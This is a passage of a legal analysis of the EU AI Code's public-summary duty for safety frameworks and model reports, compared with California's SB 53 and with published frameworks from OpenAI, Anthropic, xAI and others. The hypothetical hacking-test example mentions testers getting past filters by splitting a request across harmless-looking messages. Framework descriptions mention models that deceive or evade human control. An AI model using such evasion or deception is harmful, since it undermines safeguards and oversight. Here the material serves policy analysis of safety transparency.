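Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose the company uses Model B as the reference for Model C, Model C as the reference for Model D, and so on, with each model scoring half a point higher than the last on the biology test. After six steps, the newest model would score three points higher than the first reference, although no single comparison exceeded the margin. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly require the company to compare the newest model with Model A. The safety margin and the test of reasonable grounds should limit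 this drift. It is also debatable whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similarly safe has "completed" the full process and can become a reference itself.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or to bring the dependent model under all the commitments it had been exempt from. If Model A, the reference for Model B, lost its status on 1 March, the company might not accept until 1 September that Model B needs a summary, and the public might then wait longer for the summary itself.

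### One risk or every risk?

After the change in December, Model B with its laboratory tool might still be similarly safe with regard to hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The Code does not make clear whether its report would then be exempt from publication. Appendix 2.2 sets the test for similarity one risk at a time. Measure 7.6, which excuses some models from six-monthly updates, requires them to qualify "for each identified systemic risk". Measure 10.2 lacks that phrase and exempts a report if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model".

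The omission leaves room for three interpretations. The first is that the model must qualify for every risk, and if it does not, the company must consider a summary of the whole report. The second is that the company may leave out the risks for which the model qualifies and summarise the rest. A company could also argue that qualifying for one risk is enough, but this is less plausible. It would let the company withhold its findings on biological weapons because the model was no better at manipulation, which is very hard to reconcile with the purpose of the Chapter.

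The words "insofar as" give some support to a partial summary. But Measure 4.1 also requires the company to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and readers can't follow that judgement from a summary of one risk. Requiring every risk to qualify is therefore the better interpretation and the closest to Measure 7.6, though readers would see the biological findings under either interpretation.

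### What outsiders learn about an exemption

Measure 7.3 requires a company that relies on the exemption to explain in its Model Report how the reference model and the new model meet the criteria in Appendix 2. The AI Office can check and challenge this explanation. The Chapter doesn't require the company to tell anyone else that it has used the exemption, so the public may never learn why no summary appeared.

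The same status also ends the duty to give independent evaluators free access, so outsiders can lose both the summary and one of the best ways to test whether the company was right to withhold it.

A company that relies on the opening condition instead may leave even less of a record. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 don't expressly require it to explain in the Model Report why it considers publication unnecessary. If publication counts as a mitigation, as the glossary suggests, a decision not to publish is arguably among the key risk decisions that the AI Office can ask about under Measure 10.1. A one-line public notice stating the ground for each missing summary would remove much of the uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive, but the Chapter doesn't require one.

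### How the duty changed during drafting

The condition that publication be necessary was added late. The European Commission announced the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). According to the law firm RPC's summary of that draft, *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, companies were to publish both their Frameworks and their safety reports on each model to increase public transparency.

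The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, issued in December 2024 by the chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues), still contained a general duty to publish. Under its Commitment 21, companies would publish, "at a minimum", their Framework and Model Reports or similar documents, such as the system cards that developers often release alongside a model. They could redact information whose disclosure would substantially increase systemic risk, or commercial information whose disclosure would do harm out of proportion to the benefit for society. The stated aim was to help "the public and external researchers" understand and mitigate systemic risks, especially because the science of assessing them was so young. This duty is close to the broad reading of the final text.

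The December draft also proposed deadlines as potential performance indicators. A company would publish a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of the model's release in the EU. The draft had no exemption from publication for models similar to earlier ones.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that providers had objected to publishing Model Reports because it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the chairs allowed companies to redact commercial information and to publish a system card instead of a redacted or summarised report.

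The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same chairs and vice-chairs, Commitment II.16 limited publication to information relevant to public understanding of the risks, "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". It left the extent and conditions to a separate Measure. The chairs also dropped performance indicators from the whole Code and told readers not to expect them in the final version. This removed the proposed publication dates, which had existed only as indicators. The deadlines for filing with the AI Office were in the Measures themselves, and equivalents survive in the final text.

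The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), broadened the duty to publish in some ways and narrowed it in others. It named the documents again, where the March Commitment had referred only to relevant information, and it replaced "assessment and mitigation" with "assess and/or mitigate", so that either purpose would be enough. But it limited publication to summaries, added "insofar as", and exempted similarly safe or safer models. It also dropped the reference to public understanding and the word "enable". That word had suggested that publication should let other people assess the risks, so its removal gives some support to the narrow reading, unless the drafters were only shortening the sentence. Public transparency also went from being its own Commitment to being half of one called "Additional documentation".

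The loss of the general duty to publish and of the proposed deadlines mattered more than the move to summaries, since a company could already have met the December minimum with a system card.

### Does the AI Act require publication at all?

The providers' objection in December 2024 had a serious legal basis. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act expressly requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but Article 55 has no equivalent requirement for safety findings. A lawyer would readily infer that lawmakers left it out deliberately. The Act's confidentiality rules for material held by the regulator support the same inference.

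*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry comment on the second draft filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, made a similar but more general case. It urged the drafters to keep to the scope of the Act and warned that detailed documentation could expose trade secrets. In its passage on copyright, it objected to requirements that treat the Act's recitals as enforceable articles. It didn't mention the duty to publish Frameworks and Model Reports, so it is evidence only of a general attitude.

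The opposing argument relies on Article 55 being open-ended. The Chapter already includes many measures that the article doesn't name, such as free access for independent evaluators. If a company can't properly assess or mitigate a risk without publishing something, Article 55 requires publication. This argument supports a duty to publish only where publication is necessary, which is very nearly what Measure 10.2 provides. The drafters probably added the condition at least partly to tie the duty to the Act. In their public statement, they mention "challenging legal constraints" but don't identify them.

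The legal citations in the texts fit this explanation. In the December draft, the Commitments on notifications and documentation begin by citing the articles of the Act that they help companies fulfil, while the Commitment on public transparency cites none. In Zacherl's edition of the final text, a box citing Article 55(1) appears above Commitments 8 and 9, but Commitment 10 has no box. The missing box proves little by itself, because the edition is unofficial and Zacherl directs readers to the official documents. The edition does identify a legal basis for Measure 10.1, the record-keeping half of Commitment 10, in an annex to the Act that lists required documentation.

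Civil society called for more openness, though the available evidence is not specific to safety summaries. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the working group on governance, warned that the third draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It complained that providers need to disclose only their contact details, but this appears to concern the separate Transparency section.

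A signatory's commitment under Measure 10.2 applies regardless of what Article 55 alone would require, but because its legal basis is weak, the AI Office may be limited in what it can do if the company breaks it. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have to publish a safety summary only if Article 55 itself required it.

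## What must the summary say, and what may be left out?

When a company must publish a summary, Measure 10.2 sets few requirements for its content. A Model Report summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the systemic risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations the company has implemented. The Measure sets no minimum content for a Framework summary. The Chapter's glossary does not define "summarised" or "sensitive commercial information", so companies have to work out for themselves how short a summary may be and which business information they may leave out.

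### The minimum for a Model Report

The risk assessment runs from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, so its "results" include which risks the company found, how serious it thinks they are, and whether it accepted them. A summary that gave only test scores or only the company's conclusion would be incomplete.

The results should arguably also cover how well the safeguards work. Under Appendix 3.3, a company's model evaluations must test its safety mitigations, including against people trying to defeat them. The glossary counts model evaluation as a risk assessment technique, so the outcomes of these tests are assessment results. On this reading, a company that lists its filters must also report how often they failed.

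According to the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variations introduce a minimum and suggest that further items belong in the set. Measure 10.2 states that publication "will include" the two descriptions, so they are a minimum, although the Measure doesn't identify anything else that must appear.

A company can leave a great deal out of a "high-level" description, but the description still needs some substance. The Model Report's high-level description of a model's architecture, for example, must describe the architecture. By analogy, a public summary should identify the safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, not merely state that they exist.

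The required minimum leaves out some important material. The company must give its conclusion on whether the risks are acceptable, but the Measure doesn't expressly require its reasoning, the safety margins or the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Nor does it expressly require the company to name its outside evaluators or say if it had none. The Measure covers only "implemented" safeguards, so planned ones may be left out. A model is exempt from the Chapter's security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, so its summary may have no security measures to describe.

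### The minimum for a Framework

Only the ordinary meaning of "summarised version" determines what a Framework summary must contain, which is the main points of the longer document. Under the Chapter, a Framework's purpose is to outline how the company keeps systemic risk acceptable, so the summary should explain how the company decides what is acceptable. This is a reason to publish the risk tiers and the safeguards for each one, but a much weaker reason to publish the trigger points or the names of responsible managers.

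Companies have less reason to condense a Framework than a Model Report, because most of the full Framework is already high-level. Measure 7.7 also lets a signatory give the AI Office its Model Report through "a publicly accessible link", and publishing the full report this way would make a separate summary pointless.

### Two grounds for removal

A company may remove material if publishing it would make its safety or security mitigations less effective. The settings of a filter, or a sequence of messages that gets past it, would clearly qualify. A general list of security practices usually wouldn't, because Appendix 4 of the Chapter already publishes the standard ones, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and background checks on staff. A company tells an attacker little by confirming that it follows this list, but it has good reason to keep private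 where it departs from the list and what it does instead, because those details would reveal more.

This ground doesn't cover every dangerous detail. For example, a transcript might show the model, with its safeguards off, giving correct instructions for making a toxin. Publishing it could help a poisoner without weakening any safeguard. This gap probably matters little in practice, because a summary doesn't have to include transcripts and publishing this one could hardly be necessary to assess or mitigate risk.

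The other ground protects sensitive commercial information, and it is much harder to define. The drafters could have used the stricter EU concept of a trade secret, which Directive (EU) 2016/943 defines by three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person who controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

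Measure 10.2 sets none of these conditions. The chairs and vice-chairs use the term "trade secrets" twice in their accompanying statement, so the choice of a different phrase in the Measure suggests a wider meaning. A company could probably remove a planned release date or the name of a major customer without proving that the information has commercial value because it is secret. The Measure also lacks the December 2024 draft's test, which weighed the commercial harm of disclosure against its benefit to society.

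Poor safety test results are the hardest case. They are commercially sensitive in the sense that publishing them might drive customers away. Even the stricter definition might cover them, because a recital of the Directive treats likely harm to a company's business interests as a sign of commercial value. But if companies could remove results because they were bad, the requirement to describe results would have little effect.

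The structure of Measure 10.2 supports the same conclusion. One sentence permits companies to remove material, and the next sets the minimum for Model Reports with no exception for commercial information. The better reading is that a company may describe a sensitive result in more general terms but may not omit it. A company could reply that "such publication" refers back to a summary from which it has already removed material, but the Chapter's rule of purposive interpretation makes that reply less convincing.

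Measure 10.2 doesn't require a company to mark, describe or justify what it removes. A newly written summary has no blacked-out lines to show where text is missing. If the summary doesn't mention manipulation, readers can't tell whether the company found no material risk, cut the discussion for brevity, or removed a finding. The AI Office can find out by comparing the summary with the full report.

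### The filings and their public versions

The table applies these rules to the main items in each filing. The "must contain" column follows the text of Measure 10.2 and the glossary. The other two columns are an interpretation, and a company might reasonably classify some items differently.

| Item in the full filing | The public version must contain | It may also contain | It may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
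| **Framework:** risk tiers and acceptance criteria | No stated minimum | The tiers, their thresholds and the reasons for them | Details that would help someone defeat a safeguard |
| **Framework:** safeguards for each tier | No stated minimum | The type of safeguard at each tier | Technical settings |
| **Framework:** trigger points for quick checks | No stated minimum | The points and the reasons for them | Figures that reveal training plans |
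| **Framework:** estimates of when models will reach higher tiers | No stated minimum | Broad date ranges and assumptions | Dates that reveal product plans |
| **Framework:** responsibilities, updates and changelog | No stated minimum | Roles, procedures and reasons for changes | Sensitive details of internal organisation |
| **Model Report:** model description and specification | Nothing express | Intended uses and behaviour | Training methods and architecture |
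| **Model Report:** reasons for proceeding | Whether the company judged the risks acceptable | Its argument, safety margins and the conditions that would undermine them | Business plans and weaknesses in safeguards |
| **Model Report:** risk analysis and test results | A high-level description of the results | Scores, methods and comparisons with humans | Test questions and dangerous details |
| **Model Report:** sample transcripts | Nothing express | Harmless or edited examples | Successful attacks and dangerous answers |
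| **Model Report:** safety and security mitigations | A high-level description of those implemented | Their limits in outline | Settings, exact weaknesses and departures from standard security |
| **Model Report:** outside evaluators' reports | Nothing express | Links or findings, if the evaluators agree | Confidential passages |
| **Model Report:** changes in the risk landscape | Nothing express | A warning that, for example, the model's reasoning is harder to read | New training techniques or architectures |
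| **Model Report:** plans for the next six months | Nothing express | The general direction of development | Techniques, timing and expected capabilities |

### One test result in three versions

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into computer systems. Its Framework places a model in the second tier for cyber offence once it solves half of a private set of 40 hacking challenges. With its safeguards off, the new model solves 26 of the 40 (65%), while its predecessor solved 12 (30%). A software fault spoiled four of the 14 failed attempts, so the true score could be as high as 30 (75%). With the safeguards on, the model solves two (5%). An outside team tries 50 times to get past the filters and succeeds three times, by splitting a request across several harmless-looking messages.

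The full Model Report contains all of this, along with an account of how the company ran the tests, the random transcripts and the outside team's method, if the team's report is available. The company limits the strongest version of the model to customers whose identity it has verified, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could defend a public summary like this one:

> Without safeguards, the model solved 65% of our private hacking challenges, up from 30% for its predecessor. A software fault spoiled some attempts, so the true figure could be as high as 75%. The model is therefore in our second tier for cyber offence, which begins at 50%. With our filters on, it solved 5%. Outside testers got past the filters in 3 of 50 attempts. We also limit the strongest version to verified customers, and we judge the remaining risk acceptable. We have left out the testers' method,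 to protect the filters.

Readers learn from this version what the company measured, how uncertain the score is and how well the filters worked. Attackers learn only that the filters can fail, which they would probably assume anyway. The company does not have to include the last sentence. Leaving out the challenges themselves is ordinary condensing and needs no special grounds. The company also has a good reason to leave them out, because a future model might learn the answers during training, which would spoil the test.

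A summary could also be too thin to be useful:

> We tested the model's cyber capabilities extensively and put robust safeguards in place. We judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The two sentences give a conclusion but no results from the analysis, and they don't describe any safeguards. The company could publish the same sentences whether the model had solved 5% of the challenges or 95%. This version very probably falls below the minimum in Measure 10.2.

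A slightly longer version would be harder to challenge. The company could write that the model is in its second cyber tier, that it uses filters and verifies customers, and that it judges the risk acceptable. If the Framework summary gives the 50% threshold, readers would know that the model had crossed it, but not by how much, or that the filters had failed in testing. If it doesn't, readers would learn almost nothing from "second tier". The AI Office could object that the filter failures are among the results, but the company could answer that "high-level" permits it to leave them out.

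### How California treats redactions

California gives readers more information about what has been left out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

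Section 22757.12(f) of the new law allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that redacts on these grounds must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, to the extent that the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

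Measure 10.2 requires publication only if it is necessary, and a removal only has to serve one of the two permitted purposes. California's statute requires publication by default and allows a redaction only if it is necessary. The only commercial ground for redaction is protecting trade secrets, which the statute doesn't define. But the statute also expressly allows redactions to protect public safety, so a developer could redact the toxin instructions in the earlier example without having to argue that they would weaken a safeguard.

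The difference partly reflects what each regulator receives. The AI Office has the full filings, so it doesn't need a public note to discover a removal. SB 53 doesn't routinely require developers to file an unredacted framework or model assessment with the state, so the description and the five-year rule preserve some means of checking a redaction later. But the AI Office's access doesn't help a European researcher who has only the summary.

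California's rule applies only when a developer redacts information from a document. For individual models, SB 53 requires just summaries of the risk assessments, and a developer that writes a short summary hasn't necessarily redacted anything. So the thin version of the hacking result might not require notice in California either. The rule should have more effect on frameworks, because the law requires developers to publish the framework itself.

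The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, repeats almost word for word California's grounds for redaction, its duty to describe and justify redactions, and its five-year retention period. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

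### One document for California and the EU

A company can use the same public document in the EU and California, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the document must then meet the stricter rule on each point. California's law lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models, incident response and risks from internal use. A joint document must cover all ten, even though Measure 10.2 sets no minimum for a Framework summary.

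California's narrower commercial ground also limits what the company can remove. Suppose no outside evaluator tested its new model, and the company would rather not say so. Under the Code, it might call this sensitive commercial information, and the stated minimum doesn't expressly cover it. But if the document also serves as its California report, the company must disclose the extent of outside involvement unless one of the state's grounds applies, and it would have difficulty presenting the absence of an evaluator as a trade secret.

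California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published the 5% score from the hacking test but left out the successful attacks on its filters could therefore be asked in California whether the omission made the rest of the text misleading, a question Measure 10.2 doesn't expressly raise. The answer would depend partly on whether the risk met the state's definition of catastrophic risk. For cyberattacks, that definition covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight but doesn't expressly cover one that helps a human hacker.

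California's redaction notices may not reveal what the company removed for the EU. The ten subjects that California requires don't include the EU Framework's estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers, so a company can leave those estimates out of the joint document without redacting anything the state requires. The conduct listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include harmful manipulation either, so a company could remove its manipulation tiers and argue that it doesn't have to give notice.

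California arguably does not allow such silence, because it requires a developer to publish the framework that it implements and complies with. If the company works from a longer, confidential EU Framework, the public document might be a redacted version of it, and the notice rule would apply to whatever is missing on the ten subjects. The company could reply that it only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which a shorter document can do. Even if that reply failed, the notice would cover only material that California requires.

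A joint document with no redaction notice may therefore still omit material from the EU filing. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations may also fall under the Code but not SB 53, in which case California's notice rule wouldn't apply to its summary. A company could avoid confusion by marking every removal and stating whether it relied on the Code, the California law or both.

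## How have signatories published their frameworks?

Among the developers of the best-known models, OpenAI has most clearly labelled a document as its public summary under the Code. Anthropic and xAI have published frameworks that cover the four risks every signatory must consider, but neither has clearly identified its framework as its public summary. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each published a safety framework, but it is unclear how these frameworks relate to the Code. Mistral AI does not appear to have published one.

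### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices match new legal requirements. The document is the framework that California's SB 53 requires. For the EU, OpenAI calls it the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework, which implies that a longer version exists for the AI Office. The public document has 20 numbered pages and covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

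Measure 1.1 lists what the full Framework must contain, beginning with the systemic risk tiers and the criteria for accepting risk. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives help comparable to what public resources offer, or some technical assistance with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model lets a small organisation attack on a scale it couldn't otherwise manage, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

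The first tier of the CBRN scale covers models that give experts minor help. The second covers a model that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. The third covers a model that helps an expert create a dangerous new one or completes the whole process itself. For the second tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as newer AI tools spread. The loss-of-control scale runs from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that outperforms leading experts and may evade human control undetected. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

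OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable, but it publishes no test score at which a model enters any tier. It has fixed some performance levels in advance but doesn't include them in the summary. METR's template for an imaginary developer is much more exact, with a threshold of solving half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges. OpenAI also doesn't state which tiers its current models have reached, so readers can't confirm that each scale includes a tier the models haven't reached, as the Chapter requires. If a model reached Tier 3, the full Framework would need a fourth tier.

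The criteria for accepting risk are looser still. OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. It doesn't define the acceptable level for each tier, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It does explain one safety margin, which is that it has in some cases treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

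OpenAI's summary gives no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI does write that "this risk tier" needs further research, so the full Framework may contain one that the summary leaves out. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for this one. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on fake accounts and reach as well as persuasive text. But the Chapter requires every signatory to consider manipulation and assess its risks before release, so the AI Office would have good reason to object if the full Framework also lacks criteria for it.

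Measure 1.1 also requires a description of the safeguards for each tier. OpenAI says that it matches safeguards to a model's capabilities and names general methods such as classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers), human review and investigations, but it doesn't connect any of them to a tier. For example, it describes what a Tier 2 cyber model can do, but not what safeguards OpenAI would have to put in place before releasing one.

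OpenAI names two possible trigger points for quick checks: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. It doesn't justify either, and neither is a measurable point during training, such as a doubling of compute. The summary contains no estimates of when OpenAI's models will reach higher tiers. A company could remove such estimates as commercially sensitive, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

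OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from independent evaluators and other experts, which can help its internal Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed release. The company also draws on feedback from the US government and the European Commission when it identifies risks. It doesn't explain when it must consult outsiders or how much weight it gives their advice.

OpenAI identifies the responsible companies more clearly than the responsible people. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk. A separate company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance with California's law. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases.

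The summary is most complete on updates. Senior safety, security and legal staff can propose changes, and the legal team oversees the process. Material changes go to the board of the Irish company and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI will publish a changelog explaining its reasons within 30 days of a material update. The document has no changelog yet, as expected for a first version, but it also has no version number. OpenAI will assess the document at least once every 12 months and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow it.

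Under the Chapter, each company also sets a Security Goal that identifies the attackers its security should withstand. OpenAI lists measures such as encrypting model weights (a model's learned parameters), requiring more than one person to approve access, and screening staff. It presents staff screening and internal monitoring as protection against insiders, but doesn't say which outside attackers, such as criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, its security should withstand.

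The processes in OpenAI's summary apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This is narrower than the Chapter, which requires a company's Framework to take account of the models it is developing or using itself.

Measure 10.2 sets no minimum content for a Framework summary, so none of these omissions breaches it by itself. Omitting the safeguards is still hard to defend, because a general statement of what each tier requires would give attackers little help. OpenAI does not list what it left out or explain why.

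### What OpenAI had published before

The summary appeared almost ten months after providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Before the summary, OpenAI's main public framework was the Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a census of safety frameworks from twelve AI developers, dates its first version to December 2023 and its second to 15 April 2025. OpenAI also published system cards with its major models.

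The April 2025 version appeared three months before the final Code, so OpenAI can't have written it as a summary of a Framework under the Code. Outsiders used it as the nearest substitute. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed it and the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI beside the Code's measures on decision-making and responsibility.

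Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office a full Framework long before May, so the delay is less serious than it may look. However, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost five months before OpenAI published what it calls its California framework. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement which document served that purpose in the meantime.

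OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force, and the company uses it for practices that go beyond the law. It doesn't depend on the legislation's compute thresholds, and it may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer framework. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, describes the newer framework as building on the older one. Readers need both to understand how OpenAI makes decisions, but OpenAI has labelled only the newer one as its public summary.

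### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic publishes one document to comply with the law and another voluntarily, and it separates the two more strictly than OpenAI does. In a post of 19 December 2025, it introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that would meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The passage on the framework in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, uses the same phrase. Neither the post nor the passage mentions the Code, although Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code and praised its principle of transparency.

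The framework's content suggests that Anthropic also wrote it with the EU in mind. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which closely match the four risks that the Chapter requires every signatory to consider. Manipulation is the strongest evidence, because it isn't among the conduct listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, also uses the Code's term "systemic risk". Still, a company can use the Code's vocabulary without presenting a document as its public summary, so the status of Anthropic's framework is unclear.

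Anthropic has revised the framework three times:

- On 2 March 2026, version 1.1 changed the tiers for all four risks and added "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation.
- On 8 June, version 1.2 changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research, as well as the one for new chemical or biological weapons.
- On 24 July, version 2 changed the automated-research threshold again, to match the latest edition of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

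The March revision weakens OpenAI's case for leaving out manipulation tiers, because Anthropic published provisional tiers even though the science was just as immature. Those tiers may prove to be poor measures of the risk, but outsiders can at least discuss them.

Anthropic promises a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal where it hosts the framework, so readers can see Anthropic's description of each change but can't compare the old wording with the new. In the June entry, Anthropic describes a new threshold that would "better reflect the underlying threat model", which doesn't make clear whether the threshold became easier or harder for a model to reach.

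Anthropic first published its voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions up to 3.4, which Zhu dates to 8 July 2026. Anthropic doesn't present the policy as a public summary, and it would be incomplete as one because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber offence or manipulation. The section on publication and redactions in version 3.0 concerns the company's separate risk reports.

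Changes to the voluntary policy can still affect the legal document. Anthropic revised the compliance framework in July, 16 days after version 3.4 of the policy. Commitments have also moved between the two documents. Until February 2026, the policy included plans for independent checks of Anthropic's threat models, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not mention the move, so someone who read only the policy could conclude that the company had dropped the audits.

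### How xAI rewrote its framework in the Code's terms

xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, has published a framework that uses many of the Chapter's terms but few of its specifics. The changes to the framework are clearest in two versions from the past year.

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that it says complies with SB 53. The framework covered malicious use and loss of control, named its tests, and set two numerical limits. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The MASK limit was lenient, but outsiders could have compared it with a published score.

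The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and names none of those tests. It now covers the Chapter's four risks and follows the Chapter's steps of identifying each risk, analysing it, deciding whether it is acceptable, and adding safeguards. In two footnotes, xAI credits the Chapter for the terminology and the choice of risks. xAI doesn't call the document a public summary, and it has dropped the statement about complying with California's law.

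Much of the new text describes a process without giving the standard that xAI applies. The company says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it sets out no tiers. Two consecutive sentences, including that one, appear word for word in OpenAI's framework from a month earlier, which sets out its tiers on the next pages. xAI may have borrowed the sentences, or both companies may have used a common source.

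xAI's June version is stronger in a few places. It names four possible trigger points for quick checks, twice as many as OpenAI, though like OpenAI it doesn't justify them. It promises a full assessment of xAI's models at least once a year. It also lists the attackers that xAI's Security Goal will cover, such as insiders, state-sponsored groups and sophisticated criminals or other non-state actors. In December, xAI had claimed only that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. But the new security commitment is in the future tense, so xAI may not have completed the goal when it published the document.

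xAI's account of cyber risk has also changed. In December, it reported that outside tests found its models worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and that it therefore relied on training them to refuse criminal requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help in finding targets and developing exploits. The later statement is about frontier models in general, so it doesn't prove that xAI's own models improved this much. xAI published no explanation of what changed.

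In December, xAI also reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It said it might give unredacted versions to qualified testers or government agencies. That passage is missing from the June text, which contains no timeline estimates and no mention of removals. Readers can't tell whether xAI has nothing more to withhold or has stopped discussing what it withholds.

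### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The other three large signatories had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Google and Microsoft have revised theirs since. The dates below come from Zhu's census, which doesn't record whether a company presents its framework as its public summary under the Code.

The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It replaced version 3.0, published in September 2025, soon after providers' duties began. In version 3.0, Google removed a figure from one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". According to Zhu, Google's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 3.1, by contrast, mostly strengthened the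 framework. Zhu counted ten commitments that Google strengthened, eleven that it added and six that it weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

Microsoft's framework has the same name as OpenAI's, the Frontier Governance Framework, but it is a different and older document. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and the current one in February 2026. Microsoft had voluntarily committed to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, but has loosened this to at least every twelve months, the interval the Chapter sets for assessing a Framework. In its changelog, Microsoft describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without stating that the discussions may become less frequent.

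Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework dates from 9 February 2025, five months before the final Code, and the census records no later version. Amazon could still use it as its public summary, since Measure 10.2 doesn't require a newly written document. But it couldn't summarise anything Amazon later added to its confidential Framework to meet the final Chapter. Either Amazon made no important additions, or it still needs to summarise them publicly, or it considers a public summary unnecessary.

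### Signatories without a published framework

The census includes frameworks from only six of the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's document dates from February 2025. Many of the other 15 probably don't provide a model with systemic risk.

Mistral AI, one of Europe's best-known developers of language models, agreed to publish a safety framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in connection with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, lists Mistral among the companies that had not yet done so, and Zhu's census of September 2026 doesn't include Mistral either. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a confidential Framework, or it may consider that none of its models meets the test for systemic risk. In either case, its promise under the Seoul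 commitments would still apply, because they are separate from the Code.

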